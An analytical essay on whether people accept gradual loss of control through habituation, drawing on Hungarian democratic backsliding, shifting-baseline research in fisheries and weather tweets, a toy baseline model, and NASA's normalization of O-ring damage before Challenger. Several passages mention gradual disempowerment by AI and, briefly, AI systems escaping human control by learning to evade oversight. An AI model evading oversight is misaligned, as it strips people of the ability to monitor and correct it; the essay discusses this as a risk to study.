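# Shifting baselines and creeping normality: do people accept a gradual loss of control because they get used to it?

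## What does it mean to get used to losing control?

Viktor Orbán governed Hungary from 2010 to 2026 without abolishing elections. His party, Fidesz, rewrote the constitution, reshaped taxes and welfare to reward loyal supporters, and built a media apparatus that depended on state advertising. The former Hungarian MP Szelényi (2026) writes in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains* that Orbán had set out the plan in 2009, saying his side needed money, ideology and votes to seize power and hold it. The changes came piecemeal over years, and voters returned Fidesz to office in 2014, 2018 and 2022 before voting it out in 2026. Péter Magyar became prime minister on 9 May, with enough seats to amend the constitution.

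Political scientists call this kind of process democratic backsliding, the step-by-step weakening of democratic institutions by an elected government. Because the government took office lawfully and makes most of these changes through ordinary legislation, citizens may be unable to name a single day when democracy ended.

Many Hungarians may have put up with the changes for so long because they got used to them. An eighteen-year-old who first voted in 2022 was about six when Orbán took office, and had no adult memory of anything else. But people may also have liked what Fidesz was doing, trusted the opposition even less, heard little about the changes because they got their news from pro-Fidesz outlets, or seen no way to defeat the party. The general question is how much of people's acceptance of a gradual loss of control comes from getting used to it.

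The same question now comes up about artificial intelligence. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use the term gradual disempowerment for the loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in their roles, without any sudden takeover. They argue that this loss could become effectively irreversible. If habit explains why voters tolerate backsliding, it might have an even stronger effect when changes make life more convenient. If habit doesn't explain it, anyone who expects people to drift into dependence on AI needs another reason to think so.

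People acquiesce to a change when they don't resist it, whatever the reason. They acclimatise to a bad condition when exposure to it weakens their reaction. Acclimatisation can lead to acquiescence, but so can fear, party loyalty or a sensible judgement that the change is fine.

### How a loss comes to look normal

People judge whether things have got worse by comparing the present with a baseline, which is a past or expected state. Two people with the same facts can disagree only because their baselines differ. If something shrinks by 2 per cent a year, a person who compares each year with the one before sees a 2 per cent loss, and may reasonably think it too small to object to. After thirty-five years, a person who still compares with the beginning sees that just over half is gone.

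In formal models of choice, the equivalent of a baseline is the reference point, the expected outcome against which a person feels gain or loss. AI developers face a version of the shifting-baseline problem when they assess a new model's marginal risk, the risk it adds compared with a chosen baseline, such as the models already on the market. Each model in a series can add little risk while the total risk grows a great deal.

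The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the shifting baseline syndrome in a 1995 article about his own profession. In this syndrome, a group's idea of normal declines because its members have forgotten past conditions or never knew them. Jackson, Alexander and Sala (2011), in *Shifting baselines*, describe it as each generation regarding a poorer natural world as normal. Legal standards can slip too. For example, a statute may require a fishery to rebuild its stock to the level of twenty years ago, when boats had already depleted it.

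The group can lose its baseline in two ways. In generational amnesia, newcomers treat the conditions they first encountered as normal, and knowledge of earlier conditions is lost as older people retire or die, although no individual has forgotten anything. In personal amnesia, people forget conditions they experienced themselves. Researchers have looked for both among fishers and in people's memories of the weather. Each needs separate evidence because a society could suffer badly from one and hardly at all from the other.

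*The Catches of Global Marine Fisheries* (Pauly, 2016) illustrates the idea with photographs of anglers posing with their catch at Key West, Florida, in 1956, the 1980s and 2007. The average weight of the trophy fish fell by nearly 90 per cent, while, as High Country News observed, the smiles stayed the same size. The pictures are good evidence that the fish shrank but weaker evidence that anyone's baseline shifted, because a tourist in 2007 who had seen the 1956 photograph that morning might have smiled just as broadly.

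Creeping normality is the acceptance of a large change because it came in steps too small to provoke objection. The geographer Jared Diamond popularised the idea, as "creeping normalcy", in his book *Collapse* (2005). He had already described it in a lecture, *Why Do Some Societies Make Disastrous Decisions?* (2003), where he credits the phrase to politicians. The people who accept the change are the same people who live through it. Each year is only slightly worse than the last, so their standard for a normal year gradually drops, and decades may pass before someone realises how much better things used to be.

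Diamond's account mixes two difficulties in noticing slow change. The first is noise: temperatures vary by several degrees from summer to summer, which makes a slow trend hard to see. He thinks the medieval Greenlanders had this trouble with a cooling climate and the Maya with a drying one. Even a newly arrived statistician with a perfect memory would have it, though good records would eventually reveal the trend. The second difficulty, and the only one that is acclimatisation, is that the observer's own standard shifts. Records correct this only if somebody thinks to consult them.

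Diamond's best-known illustration also mixes two explanations. In *Easter's End* (Diamond, 1995), he writes that the trees of Easter Island became fewer, smaller and less important over the generations, until no one would have noticed the felling of the last small palm. But he also supposes that any islander who warned about deforestation would have been overruled by the carvers, bureaucrats and chiefs whose jobs depended on it. This second explanation is about power, and it works even if everybody remembers the forest. The island is weak evidence for either explanation, because researchers now dispute Diamond's account of the collapse. Discover's *The Demise of Easter Island's Eco-Collapse Parable* covers this reversal.

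Normalization of deviance is the process by which an organisation comes to treat departures from its own standard as acceptable. The sociologist Diane Vaughan introduced the term in 1996, in her book on the loss of the space shuttle *Challenger*. Unlike Pauly's syndrome, it does not require anyone to forget. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) found that everyone concerned at NASA knew about the recurring damage to the shuttle's seals. Engineers and managers analysed it after each flight, agreed that the risk was acceptable, and used that decision as a precedent for the next one. So an organisation can keep excellent records and still lower its standard, because its members come to interpret those records differently.

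The frog that would jump out of hot water but sits still in a slowly heated pot is the usual image for getting used to a gradual loss of control, but it is a figure of speech, not evidence. Real frogs leave as the heat rises. *Effects of dehydration on thermoregulatory behavior and thermal tolerance limits* (Guevara-Molina, Gomes and Camacho, 2020) reports that fully hydrated bullfrogs, gradually warmed in a metal container, climbed out at a body temperature of about 36 °C however slowly the heat rose.

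### Not noticing, not minding, not acting

People who do not resist a change may not have noticed it, may have noticed it and not mind, or may mind but do nothing. An observer cannot tell which from an election result or a poorly attended protest.

The young Hungarian voter who has known only one government is a plausible example of someone who doesn't notice a loss of control. Before the final launch, the engineers Vaughan studied saw the problems but were no longer alarmed by them. A civil servant may think a new media law is disgraceful but do nothing because she expects to lose her job if she tells anyone.

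Failing to notice a change and ceasing to mind it count as getting used to it only if exposure caused them. Besides creeping normalcy, Diamond gives two reasons why a society may fail to perceive a problem that has already arrived, and neither involves getting used to it. The origin of the problem may be invisible, as it was in Australia, where rain had leached nutrients from the soil long before the first colonists planted crops. Or the people in charge may be far away, like the Seattle executives of a timber company who may not realise that weeds are overrunning its forests in Montana.

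People may also not mind losing control because they justifiably trust whoever takes it. A patient who lets a surgeon decide how to operate may be right to feel relaxed about it, because the surgeon knows more and other people check the surgeon's results. Others never objected in the first place, such as a party loyalist who welcomed every one of Orbán's laws on the day it passed. To show acclimatisation, we need some sign that the person would have minded without the exposure.

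People who mind a loss of control but do not act have not got used to it, and this may be the most common of the three. Diamond describes four ways that groups fail, in sequence. They may fail to anticipate a problem, fail to perceive it once it arrives, fail to try to solve it, or try and not succeed. Although he popularised the idea of creeping normalcy, he thinks the failure to try is perhaps the most common. He explains it mainly by a clash of interests, in which a few people gain a lot from a bad situation and know it, while the many who lose each lose a little. Mining pollution in Montana, for example, could continue without people forgetting cleaner conditions. Until 1971 companies there typically dumped copper and arsenic waste into rivers, because no state law made them clean up an abandoned mine. When the state passed one, companies found that they could extract the ore and then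 declare bankruptcy, which has left the public with billions of dollars in costs.

Uncertainty can have the same effect as powerlessness. Someone who dislikes a new law on the courts may be unsure whether it is a real threat or a clumsy reform, and may wait for the next step before deciding. By then the courts may have less power to stop that step.

The remedies also differ. An old photograph, or an account of how the courts worked in 2009, could help a person who has not noticed the change, but not someone who remembers 2009 well and has lacked a candidate able to win. Hungary's political shift in 2026 was large, and OSW's *Magyar's first 100 days in office* (2026), a commentary from a Warsaw research centre, reports high public trust in the new government as it dismantles the old system. It seems more likely that many Hungarians had minded for some time than that they had forgotten what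 was missing. But this evidence is only suggestive, since a new grievance could also have made people mind who previously had not.

### What there is to lose

Control here means the practical ability to understand what is happening, refuse it, correct it, and take back decisions one has handed over. Formal authority alone is not enough. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of routes to catastrophe, uses a notional scale of effective human agency, from 0 for none to 1 for strong influence, on which people could score near 0 while keeping their legal authority. A low score describes only the situation at the time of assessment. The paper considers disempowerment permanent only if people have also lost for good every realistic means of restoring their influence.

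By that standard, Hungarian voters lost a lot of control under Orbán but kept enough to remove him. They are recovering the rest more slowly. In June 2026 Szelényi pointed to loyalists still in their posts, including President Tamás Sulyok, and to €16 billion of EU money still frozen over rule-of-law breaches. The legal scholar Scheppele (2026), in *Can Péter Magyar Restore Hungary’s Democracy?*, considers undoing the damage harder than winning the election. By September Carothers (2026), in *How Is Hungary’s New Government Doing?*, described a government that stumbled occasionally but was pressing ahead. The loss was still reversible after sixteen years of acquiescence, though reversing it had become difficult.

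For decisions that machines make, the corresponding term is human oversight, which means people's ability to monitor, stop, correct or reverse what an automated system does. Writers on AI often use "loss of control" for something more dramatic. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert assessment of the technology, uses the phrase for AI systems operating outside anyone's control, which might happen if they learned to evade oversight, according to Inside Privacy's *International AI Safety Report 2026 Examines AI Capabilities, Risks, and Safeguards*. In the wider, practical sense, a bank would have lost control of its lending if it let software decide on loans and, ten years later, employed nobody who could assess an application without it, even if the software had never disobeyed an instruction.

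As in Hungary, it is unclear whether the bank's staff got used to this or saw it coming but would have lost too much by stopping. Writers on gradual disempowerment give different answers. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) warns that decreases in human control may be too subtle for anyone to detect before people have ceded authority. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use AI models, describes a path that everyone might notice, in which people working with AI assistants outcompete people working alone, even where the AI-assisted work fits human values less well. A firm on that path would be like the fisherman in Diamond's lecture, who can see that the stock is falling but keeps fishing because someone else will catch the fish if he does not.

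## Do people lose track of slow decline?

Diamond's fisherman knows that the stock is falling, whereas Pauly's 1995 essay describes experts who do not know how far it has fallen. He argued that fisheries scientists take the stock sizes and mix of species at the start of their careers as the baseline for judging later change. After a few generations, the profession underestimates how much has been lost to fishing and sets its recovery targets too low, even if every scientist measured carefully.

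Pauly thought old stories could help, and he wanted fisheries science to use them as astronomers still use ancient sightings of comets and sunspots. He mentioned a colleague's grandfather who fished for mackerel in the 1920s in the Kattegat, between Denmark and Sweden. Bluefin tuna got tangled in his nets, which annoyed him because there was no market for them.

Pauly was describing a habit he had seen in his field, and he did not test it with a survey. H. C. Dannevig, an Australian fisheries superintendent, had come close to doing so ninety years earlier. Alleway, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *The shifting baseline syndrome as a connective concept*, cite his 1903 report on whether fishers thought the supply of Murray cod was the same as before or declining. The fishers' opinions changed evenly with age. Dannevig took this as evidence about the cod, but researchers since Pauly have usually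 taken the same pattern as evidence about the fishers.

### What older fishers remember

Ten years after Pauly's essay, Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues (2005) wrote that nobody had yet tested the idea quantitatively. They interviewed 108 fishers from three generations in Mexico's Gulf of California, where fish populations had declined steeply over about sixty years. When asked what had once been abundant and was now depleted, young fishers listed only a fifth as many species as old fishers did, and a quarter as many places to fish. On their best day, old fishers had caught up to 25 times as many Gulf grouper, a large reef fish, as young fishers had on theirs.

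Some of these ratios could arise without any forgetting. A man of seventy has had more years in which to see a species disappear and more days on which to set a personal record. Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues found no sign that losses had slowed in the young fishers' time. If losses come at a constant rate, someone with five times the experience will have seen five times as many, and a young fisher who names only a few is accurately describing his own career.

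The better evidence for generational amnesia is that few young fishers appreciated that large species had ever been common or that sites near the shore had ever been productive. They worked alongside older men who could remember when large fish were plentiful. Either the older men had not passed this knowledge on, or the younger ones had not believed them.

Surveys elsewhere show a similar difference by age or experience. *Quantifying Species Abundance Trends in the Northern Gulf of California* reports that older fishers tended to see a larger decline since 1970 than younger ones did. Using the same starting year for everyone partly answers the objection that old people have simply seen more. In *Fishers' knowledge detects ecological decay in the Mediterranean Sea*, novices named an average of 2.5 depleted commercial species, experienced fishers 3.7 and veterans 5.4. For invertebrates, such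 as starfish and sponges, the averages were 0.6, 3.1 and 3.9. Every veteran could name at least one sea-floor species that had declined, while 46 per cent of the novices thought none had. But experience accounted for only about 17 per cent of the variation in the number of species named, so fishers with similar experience still gave very different answers.

*Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* reports that in Arraial do Cabo, Brazil, 73 per cent of the older fishers who worked with beach seines, long nets hauled in from the shore, recognised one local shark as overexploited. Beginners believed that it was naturally rare. They had seen less of the decline, and they also held a mistaken belief about the past. As the big predators declined, fishers turned to species that earlier crews had ignored or used as bait, so newcomers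 now learn the trade on those species.

Sáenz-Arroyo and colleagues concluded that such rapid shifts help to explain why society tolerates a creeping loss of wildlife. Their figures are much better evidence for the shifts than for their effect on tolerance. They asked people what the sea used to contain, but a fisher can know that grouper were once plentiful and still oppose a limit on his catch. The old fishers also noticed the decline, much of which happened during their working lives, but their awareness did not stop it.

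### When a gap in memory counts as a shifted baseline

When old and young people perceive change differently, the young may have forgotten the past or the old may be exaggerating. Papworth and colleagues (2009) therefore identify shifting baseline syndrome only if the ecosystem has changed and the changes people perceive are consistent with the biological data. If both conditions hold, a difference in perception by age or experience suggests generational amnesia. Personal amnesia is more likely if people who lived through the change believe that things were always as they are now.

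Without the first condition, a researcher could diagnose amnesia in young people who correctly see no change. The second guards against nostalgia, since people also imagine declines that never took place. Together, the conditions make the syndrome harder to establish than the fisher surveys might suggest, because they require animal counts from decades ago. Such counts exist for the birds around a Yorkshire village where Papworth and colleagues did one of their case studies. They asked villagers about the birds and found signs of both generational and personal amnesia.

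Later work is mixed. According to the Royal Holloway, University of London release *Younger generation fail to notice environmental decline due to generational amnesia* (2020), a British study by Lizzie Jones and colleagues also found generational amnesia. But Alleway and colleagues point to a 2021 study in which shifting baselines had little or no influence on how people perceived environmental change. They accept that baselines vary over time, but they think researchers still lack evidence on why whole groups shift together and why nobody notices, the part of the idea that makes it a syndrome.

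They also object that research on shifting baselines often assumes human influence runs in one direction, from a pristine past to a damaged present. But some species recover, and people with a low baseline may then see them as invasive or overabundant. Someone who grew up on a coast without seals might regard a returning colony as an infestation, so a shifted baseline can also make people object to an improvement.

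Their more political complaint is that whoever sets a baseline decides the point from which changes count. Colonial governments described land as untouched wilderness, which made it easier to take from the people who had looked after it for thousands of years. An older baseline is therefore not automatically better, and it may leave out some of the people who were there.

Even so, recovering a lost baseline has sometimes changed what people do. In eastern Australia, researchers reconstructed snapper catches from up to sixty years before the period covered by the official stock assessment, and managers moved the start of their model back. In southern Australia, oyster reefs had disappeared so completely that people no longer knew of the loss. After historians and ecologists documented it, public and private money went into restoration, with more than forty shellfish reef projects planned across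 five states by 2023. Restoring an oyster reef threatens fewer livelihoods than closing a fishery does, but this is reasonable evidence that ignorance had been holding people back, at least where few of them stood to lose from the remedy.

### How fast unusual weather becomes normal

Generations take decades to replace one another. If people lost track of decline only through this turnover, they would mostly keep track of a change that took ten years, because nearly everyone affected would remember the beginning. The best evidence that baselines can move much faster comes from Americans' posts about the weather.

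In *Rapidly declining remarkability of temperature anomalies may obscure public perception*, Moore, Obradovich and colleagues (2019) asked whether people comment less on an unusual temperature once they have experienced it for several years. They collected 2.18 billion tweets posted from known locations in the continental United States between March 2014 and November 2016. They used a list of words to identify tweets about weather, and checked the method by reading 6,000 tweets themselves.

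The tweets covered less than three years, too short a period to observe people getting used to something over a decade, so the researchers relied on the country's uneven warming. A week in late March might be much warmer than in the 1980s in one county and hardly any different in another. For each county and week of the year, they calculated how far the temperature in each of the previous fifteen years had departed from the 1981 to 1990 average. They then compared the volume of weather tweets in places with different temperature histories, after allowing for rain, cloud, humidity, the number of Twitter users, the season and lasting differences between counties.

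Moore and colleagues found that people tweeted more about weather that was unusual for the place and time of year. In the coldest quarter of the data, a week 3 °C colder than the reference drew extra comment at first, but no longer did so after more than five consecutive years of such cold. The pattern fitted a baseline based on the weather of the previous two to eight years, with the weather two to four years earlier counting most. Hot and humid weather seemed to become unremarkable even faster, but there was less data for it and the estimates are less precise. Including dry heat made the effect smaller and more uncertain. The evidence is therefore firmer for cold than for heat, even though the study is about global warming.

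People might stop commenting on the weather for two reasons. They might have adapted, by buying warmer coats or installing air conditioning, so that it no longer bothered them. Or it might bother them as much as ever but no longer surprise them. To tell these apart, Moore and colleagues used software that scores text as positive or negative to analyze tweets that did not mention the weather. Extreme temperatures worsened the general mood of these tweets even after five to ten years of continuous exposure, long after people had stopped remarking on the temperatures. UC Davis' own account of the study, *Tweets Tell Scientists How Quickly We Normalize Unusual Weather*, quotes Moore as saying that "extreme temperatures still make people miserable, but they stop talking about it".

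People in the study tweeted less about the weather over time, but their mood did not recover, which suggests that they had not adapted. An official who took the lack of complaints as a sign of comfort would have been wrong. However, finding no sign of adaptation does not rule out a small amount of it, and the mood of a tweet is only a rough measure of how someone is doing.

It is harder to say why people stop commenting. People post what they think their followers will find interesting, so someone in Minnesota may remember the winters of her childhood perfectly and still see no point in tweeting about the sixth odd winter in a row. Moore and colleagues infer a baseline from the volume of comment, but people can stop commenting on something that is no longer news without forgetting it. Their results are therefore compatible with personal amnesia but do not demonstrate it. Demonstrating it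 would require asking the same people, years apart, what they thought normal weather was. The tweets also come only from people who used Twitter and shared their location. News coverage may have prompted some of them to post, although media organisations themselves wrote fewer than 5 per cent of a sample that the researchers inspected.

A tweet about the cold is also not a political demand. Moore and colleagues made a first attempt to connect the two by comparing counties. They found that belief in climate change was related to temperatures measured against the moving baseline, even after allowing for warming since the 1980s. They describe this result as initial, but it suggests that recent experience has some influence on people's opinions as well as on what they tweet about.

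Moore and colleagues also projected what such a short baseline would mean for the rest of the century if greenhouse gas emissions stayed high. In their climate simulations, American temperatures rise far above those of 1981 to 2010 but stay only slightly above a baseline that follows a few years behind, and in 26 per cent of years they are cooler than people would expect. This projection assumes that people will keep adjusting in the same way at temperatures that nobody in the data had experienced. Moore and colleagues doubt that people would adjust in this way to floods, fires and storms, which are more dramatic and may be harder to get used to.

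### A lake that stops freezing

People can also underrate a slow change when they can see the whole record. One study of this, *Informing the Boiling Frog*, began with Grace Liu, a Princeton undergraduate who wanted to know how climate change had affected a town without floods or wildfires. She went through old newspapers and talked to long-term residents about Lake Carnegie, where people used to skate. The lake now rarely froze, and the residents had noticed this and felt it as a loss, whatever they thought about the average temperature.

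Liu, Snell and colleagues (2025) tested this observation in a series of experiments with 799 participants, reported in *Binary climate data visuals amplify perceived impact of climate change*. Participants read about a fictional town with cold winters and a tradition of skating on the lake. Some then saw a graph of the town's average winter temperature from 1939 to 2019, while others saw a chart that showed only whether the lake froze each winter. The researchers generated the two sets of data so that the trend over time was equally strong in both. Everyone then rated how much climate change had affected the town.

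The people who saw the lake chart gave higher ratings, by an average of 0.40 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.26 to 0.54). If you picked one person at random from each group, the one who had seen the lake chart would give the higher rating about 61 per cent of the time. SciCommBites' *Graphs that make the frog jump* gives the average ratings as 7.5 out of 10 for the lake chart and 6.6 for the temperature curve, and as 7.8 and 6.7 in a version that used real records from five lakes. The difference is consistent, but the people who saw the temperature curve also gave fairly high ratings.

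Liu and colleagues think that yes-or-no data create an illusion of a sudden shift. A run of winters when the lake froze, then a mixture, then a run when it didn't looks like a before and an after, even if the underlying change was steady. In a follow-up, they asked 398 people whether the pattern changed at some point. According to SciCommBites, 73 per cent of those shown the lake chart saw such a point, compared with 56 per cent of those shown the temperature curve, and the lake-chart group also agreed more closely about when it was. In both groups, people who saw a break rated the impact higher.

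This fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because people already worried about the climate may be quicker to see a break in any graph. The charts also differ in content as well as shape. Everyone had read about the skating, but only one group saw a chart that showed it disappearing. The team accepts that emotional connection and the lower mental effort of reading a yes-or-no chart could also contribute.

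The participants saw eighty years of records at once, in a few minutes, about a town that many of them knew to be imaginary. They had no earlier conditions to forget, so the experiment provides little evidence about acclimatisation. It does show that a complete record may not be enough to make a slow loss look serious, and that the form of the record matters. Accurate temperature curves, for example, could leave readers fairly calm.

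The obvious lesson for anyone who wants to make slow change visible is to find thresholds that matter to people and record each year which side conditions fell on. *How clear and simple data visualizations bring the climate crisis home*, by Dubey, one of the researchers, gives the example of charts that mark whether each year in Toronto or Berlin had a white Christmas. Dubey also likes an Economist graphic that reduces the decline of Arctic sea ice to three snapshots, from 1980, 2000 and 2019. Readers can see the lost ice by comparing the maps, but would have to work it out from a sloping line.

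The method has two weaknesses. Someone who chooses the threshold after looking at the data can make a trivial trend look like a sudden change, so it is better to choose it beforehand and for a reason, such as whether the ice will bear a skater. A yes-or-no record also has to cover many years. Once the lake has stopped freezing, a chart of the last eight winters shows no change, and eight years is about as far back as the baseline in Moore's study reached. The team leaves for future work the question of whether any of this leads to action.

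### A moving baseline in numbers

A small model with invented numbers illustrates how people could miss a loss of any size if they judged the present only against a baseline that follows a few years behind.

Suppose that conditions start at 100 points and fall by d points every year. People start with a baseline of 100 too. Each year the baseline closes a share λ (lambda) of the gap between itself and last year's condition. If C is the condition and B the baseline, then

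B(this year) = B(last year) + λ × [C(last year) − B(last year)].

The felt loss is B − C, the distance between what people regard as normal and what they have. Each year it shrinks by the share λ, because the baseline has moved, and grows by d, because conditions have got worse. After t years it is

felt loss = (d/λ) × [1 − (1 − λ)^t].

The term in square brackets approaches 1 without reaching it, so the felt loss never exceeds d/λ. At that level, the yearly adjustment cancels the yearly decline. The total loss, d × t, keeps growing.

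With d = 2 and λ = 0.25, the loss people feel never exceeds 8 points. If they object only once they feel a loss of 10 points, they never object, even though they have lost 60 points after thirty years. With d = 3 and the same λ, the ceiling on felt loss rises to 12 points, and they object in year seven, when they have lost 21 points.

| Year | Total lost, d = 2 | Felt loss, d = 2 | Total lost, d = 3 | Felt loss, d = 3 |
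| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 2.0 | 3 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 10 | 6.1 | 15 | 9.2 |
| 7 | 14 | 6.9 | 21 | 10.4 |
| 10 | 20 | 7.5 | 30 | 11.3 |
| 30 | 60 | just under 8 | 90 | just under 12 |

Whether people object depends on the speed of the decline, not its size. With these numbers, the threshold is 2.5 points a year, which is λ times the 10-point felt loss at which they object. People eventually object to a decline slightly faster than that, but never to a slower one, however long it lasts. They would object at once to a single fall of 12 points. If nothing else happened, the felt loss would drop to 9 the following year, below the level at which they object, so anyone who wanted to use the public's anger would have about a year.

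The choice of 0.25 has some basis. In this model the baseline is a weighted average of past conditions, with an average age of 1/λ, or four years, which is within the range of two to eight years that Moore and colleagues estimated. Their baseline is also a weighted average of past years and leads to the same kind of ceiling. If all the weight lies between two and eight years ago, the felt loss under a steady decline settles between 2d and 8d.

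The result is very different if the baseline moves only as generations replace one another. With λ at 0.025, so that the average age is forty years, people facing a decline of 2 points a year object in year six. Generational amnesia alone could hide a decline that takes a century or more, but it doesn't explain well why people accept one that takes ten or twenty years, unless something faster also shifts the baseline.

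The model is a simplification in which everyone has the same baseline and breaking point, and people who object can do something about the loss. It also describes what people remark on, not how badly off they are. In Moore's data, the discomfort remained after the comments stopped, so the total loss is a better measure of the damage than the felt loss.

Its strongest assumption is that nobody gives weight to the original conditions. If people instead base a tenth of their judgement on the first year, because they have kept a photograph or a set of accounts, and the rest on the moving baseline, the loss they perceive no longer has a ceiling. The part tied to the first year grows for as long as the decline continues. With d = 2, people who would never have objected under the original assumption object in year fifteen, after losing 30 points.

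## How do organisations come to accept warning signs?

A written standard ought to keep an organisation from losing track of how things used to be. NASA had one for the joints of the space shuttle's two solid rocket boosters. Each booster was a stack of steel segments, and two rubber O-rings sealed each joint to keep burning gas from escaping. Neither NASA nor Morton Thiokol, which built the booster motors, expected hot gas to touch the rings. If the primary ring failed, the secondary ring was supposed to hold. On 28 January 1986 a joint in the right booster failed, and *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, killing its crew of seven.

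By then NASA had been flying with damaged rings for more than four years. Most of what we know about those years comes from the Rogers Commission's 1986 report on the Challenger accident and from Vaughan's later archival research.

The problem first appeared in 1977, before the shuttle flew, when Thiokol filled a booster case with water at about one and a half times the pressure of a firing motor. The engineers had expected pressure to close the joint, but it opened slightly. Thiokol doubted that the opening mattered much. Leon Ray, an engineer at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters, wrote that leaving the design alone was unacceptable. In 1979 he drafted a memo, signed by his branch chief, that rejected Thiokol's position as "completely unacceptable". The Commission found no reply to the memo, and NASA kept the design.

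### Each flight set the standard for the next

After the shuttle's second flight, in November 1981, inspectors found that gas had eroded a primary ring to a depth of 0.053 inches (1.3 mm). Nobody raised it at the readiness review for the third flight. For the next two years damage was rare, and NASA had not settled on how much to allow.

In her 1996 book, Vaughan describes the five-step cycle that formed such a view. Engineers find a sign of possible danger, and the organisation officially acknowledges it. They review the evidence, officials accept the risk, and the shuttle flies. When the next sign appears, people compare it with what they accepted last time, not with the original design.

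One complete cycle began with flight 41-B in February 1984. Inspectors found eroded rings in both boosters, and Thiokol filed a problem report. Its engineers calculated that a jet of gas could remove at most 0.090 inches from a ring, and in a laboratory test a ring with 0.095 inches missing had still sealed. On 30 March NASA's top-level review approved the next flight, accepting that some erosion might occur. The shuttle took off on 6 April and came back with another eroded ring. The original standard had allowed no contact with hot gas, but people now worked to a limit of 0.090 inches of erosion, about 5 per cent less than the ring in the test had lost.

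| Flight | What inspectors found | How officials responded |
| --- | --- | --- |
| STS-2, November 1981 | First erosion in flight, 0.053 inches deep | Did not discuss it at the next readiness review |
| 41-B, February 1984 | Eroded rings in both boosters | Accepted some erosion, up to a calculated maximum of 0.090 inches |
| 51-C, January 1985 | Soot behind primary rings and heat damage to a secondary ring, after the coldest launch so far | Accepted the risk, although Thiokol called the condition "not desirable" |
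| 51-B, April 1985 | A primary ring that never sealed and lost 0.171 inches; a secondary ring that lost 0.032 inches | Imposed a formal launch constraint, then waived it for each later flight |

The nozzle damage on 51-B was almost twice the calculated maximum. The engineers blamed the leak test that crews ran on each joint before launch. They thought that at low pressure, the putty that shielded the rings from heat could hide a ring that was not sealing. To fix this, they raised the test pressure for the nozzle joint.

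High-pressure tests also blew holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rings. When NASA doubled the test pressure at the nozzle in late 1983, the share of flights with damaged nozzle rings rose from 12 to 56 per cent. When it doubled the pressure again in 1985, the share rose to 88 per cent. Witnesses from NASA and Thiokol told the Commission that they had known about this side effect. They accepted it because they wanted to be sure that each joint passed the test.

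Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters at NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, imposed a launch constraint over O-ring damage in July 1985, then waived it six times in a row before *Challenger*'s last flight. One commissioner suggested that NASA had loosened its criteria for flying as the damage grew. Mulloy agreed that this was true of the case in which the primary O-ring had failed to seal.

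Yet the damage itself varied from flight to flight. The 0.053 inches from 1981 remained the deepest erosion anyone found in a field joint, the type that later failed on *Challenger*, and several flights came back with no damage at all. Vaughan, in *System Effects*, argues that this unevenness made the danger harder to recognise. When a good flight followed a bad one, engineers believed they had fixed the problem. The cold before flight 51-C was so unusual for Florida that they did not expect it again. Once damage appeared on most flights, they took it as a sign that the joint was behaving as predicted. Diamond's creeping normality, in which each year is slightly worse than the last, does not describe this well, because only the official limit moved in one direction.

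### Did managers knowingly break the rules?

Vaughan chose the Challenger case because she was looking for an organisation that had broken its own rules. She told Columbia Magazine, in *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*, that the Commission's report had led her to expect "amoral, calculating managers". But in the National Archives she found that NASA had a clear decision-making procedure and followed it consistently. She also concluded that the commissioners had not understood the language NASA's managers used.

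The hearings contain at least one likely example. Mulloy testified that a launch constraint was something NASA had to "address" before flying, and Rogers asked whether he meant "think about it". To an outsider, six waivers sound like six ignored orders not to fly. Mulloy explained that at each review he had to present data showing that the latest damage was within NASA's experience and that the earlier reasons for accepting it still held. This procedure compared each flight with the ones before it.

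Vaughan also points out that NASA stopped flying for other faults, such as a cracked fuel duct to the main engine, when engineers saw a clear threat to the shuttle. This is good evidence that managers wouldn't fly regardless of the danger. It doesn't show that they weighed the O-rings fairly, because a manager under pressure may stop for an obvious danger and still be too ready to believe reassuring evidence about an ambiguous one.

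Before Vaughan, the Rogers Commission had already noticed that NASA and Thiokol kept increasing the damage they considered acceptable. One commissioner, the physicist Richard Feynman, compared NASA's reasoning to Russian roulette, in which surviving one turn becomes a reason to take another. But the Commission put more weight on bad judgement and failed communication. The senior officials who approved the launch did not know the recent history of the joint, or that Thiokol's engineers had advised against launching below 53 °F (12 °C). The Commission thought it highly unlikely that they would have approved it if they had known. According to *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall center, the Commission held that managers at Marshall and Thiokol knew of the hazard or should have known.

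The two accounts conflict on who knew what. Vaughan writes that everyone at the agency knew about the O-ring problem. John Young, the head of the astronaut office, wrote after the accident that it was a "secret seal" that nobody he knew had known about. Milton Silveira, NASA's chief engineer, said he would have insisted on a redesign in 1982 if he had known that the secondary ring was unreliable. Both men had reason to claim ignorance after the accident, but the paperwork partly supports them. After flight 51-C, the 18-page briefing that Mulloy took to the project-level review named cold as a concern. By the top-level review nine days later, it had been cut to a single chart that did not mention temperature.

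Vaughan calls this structural secrecy. People at each level relied on the level below for information, and the seriousness of the problem got lost on the way up without anyone hiding it. I think that description is fair, but it limits how much acclimatisation can explain, because officials who had seen only the chart could not have got used to damage whose extent they never knew. They were closer to Diamond's Seattle executives, who were far from the weeds on their land.

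Other people knew about the danger and were alarmed. In July 1985 Roger Boisjoly, an engineer at Thiokol, warned his vice-president that the same failure in a field joint could kill people. In October his colleague Robert Ebeling wrote a report on the repair team's slow progress that began with the word "HELP!" Ebeling also told teammates that Thiokol should stop shipping motors, though he later said he hadn't told the right people. On the night before the launch, Thiokol's engineers advised against it, but their managers overruled them. Normalization of deviance therefore explains the years up to early 1985 better than it explains the last night, when people who had not got used to the danger lacked the power to stop the launch.

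An ordinary mistake with data also played a part. That night, managers looked at the temperatures of the flights on which field joints had suffered heat damage and saw no pattern, but they left out the undamaged flights. With those included, damage occurred on all four launches at 63 °F (17 °C) or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66 °F (19 °C) or above. A newcomer could have made the same mistake with the same chart, so it need not have come from getting used to the damage.

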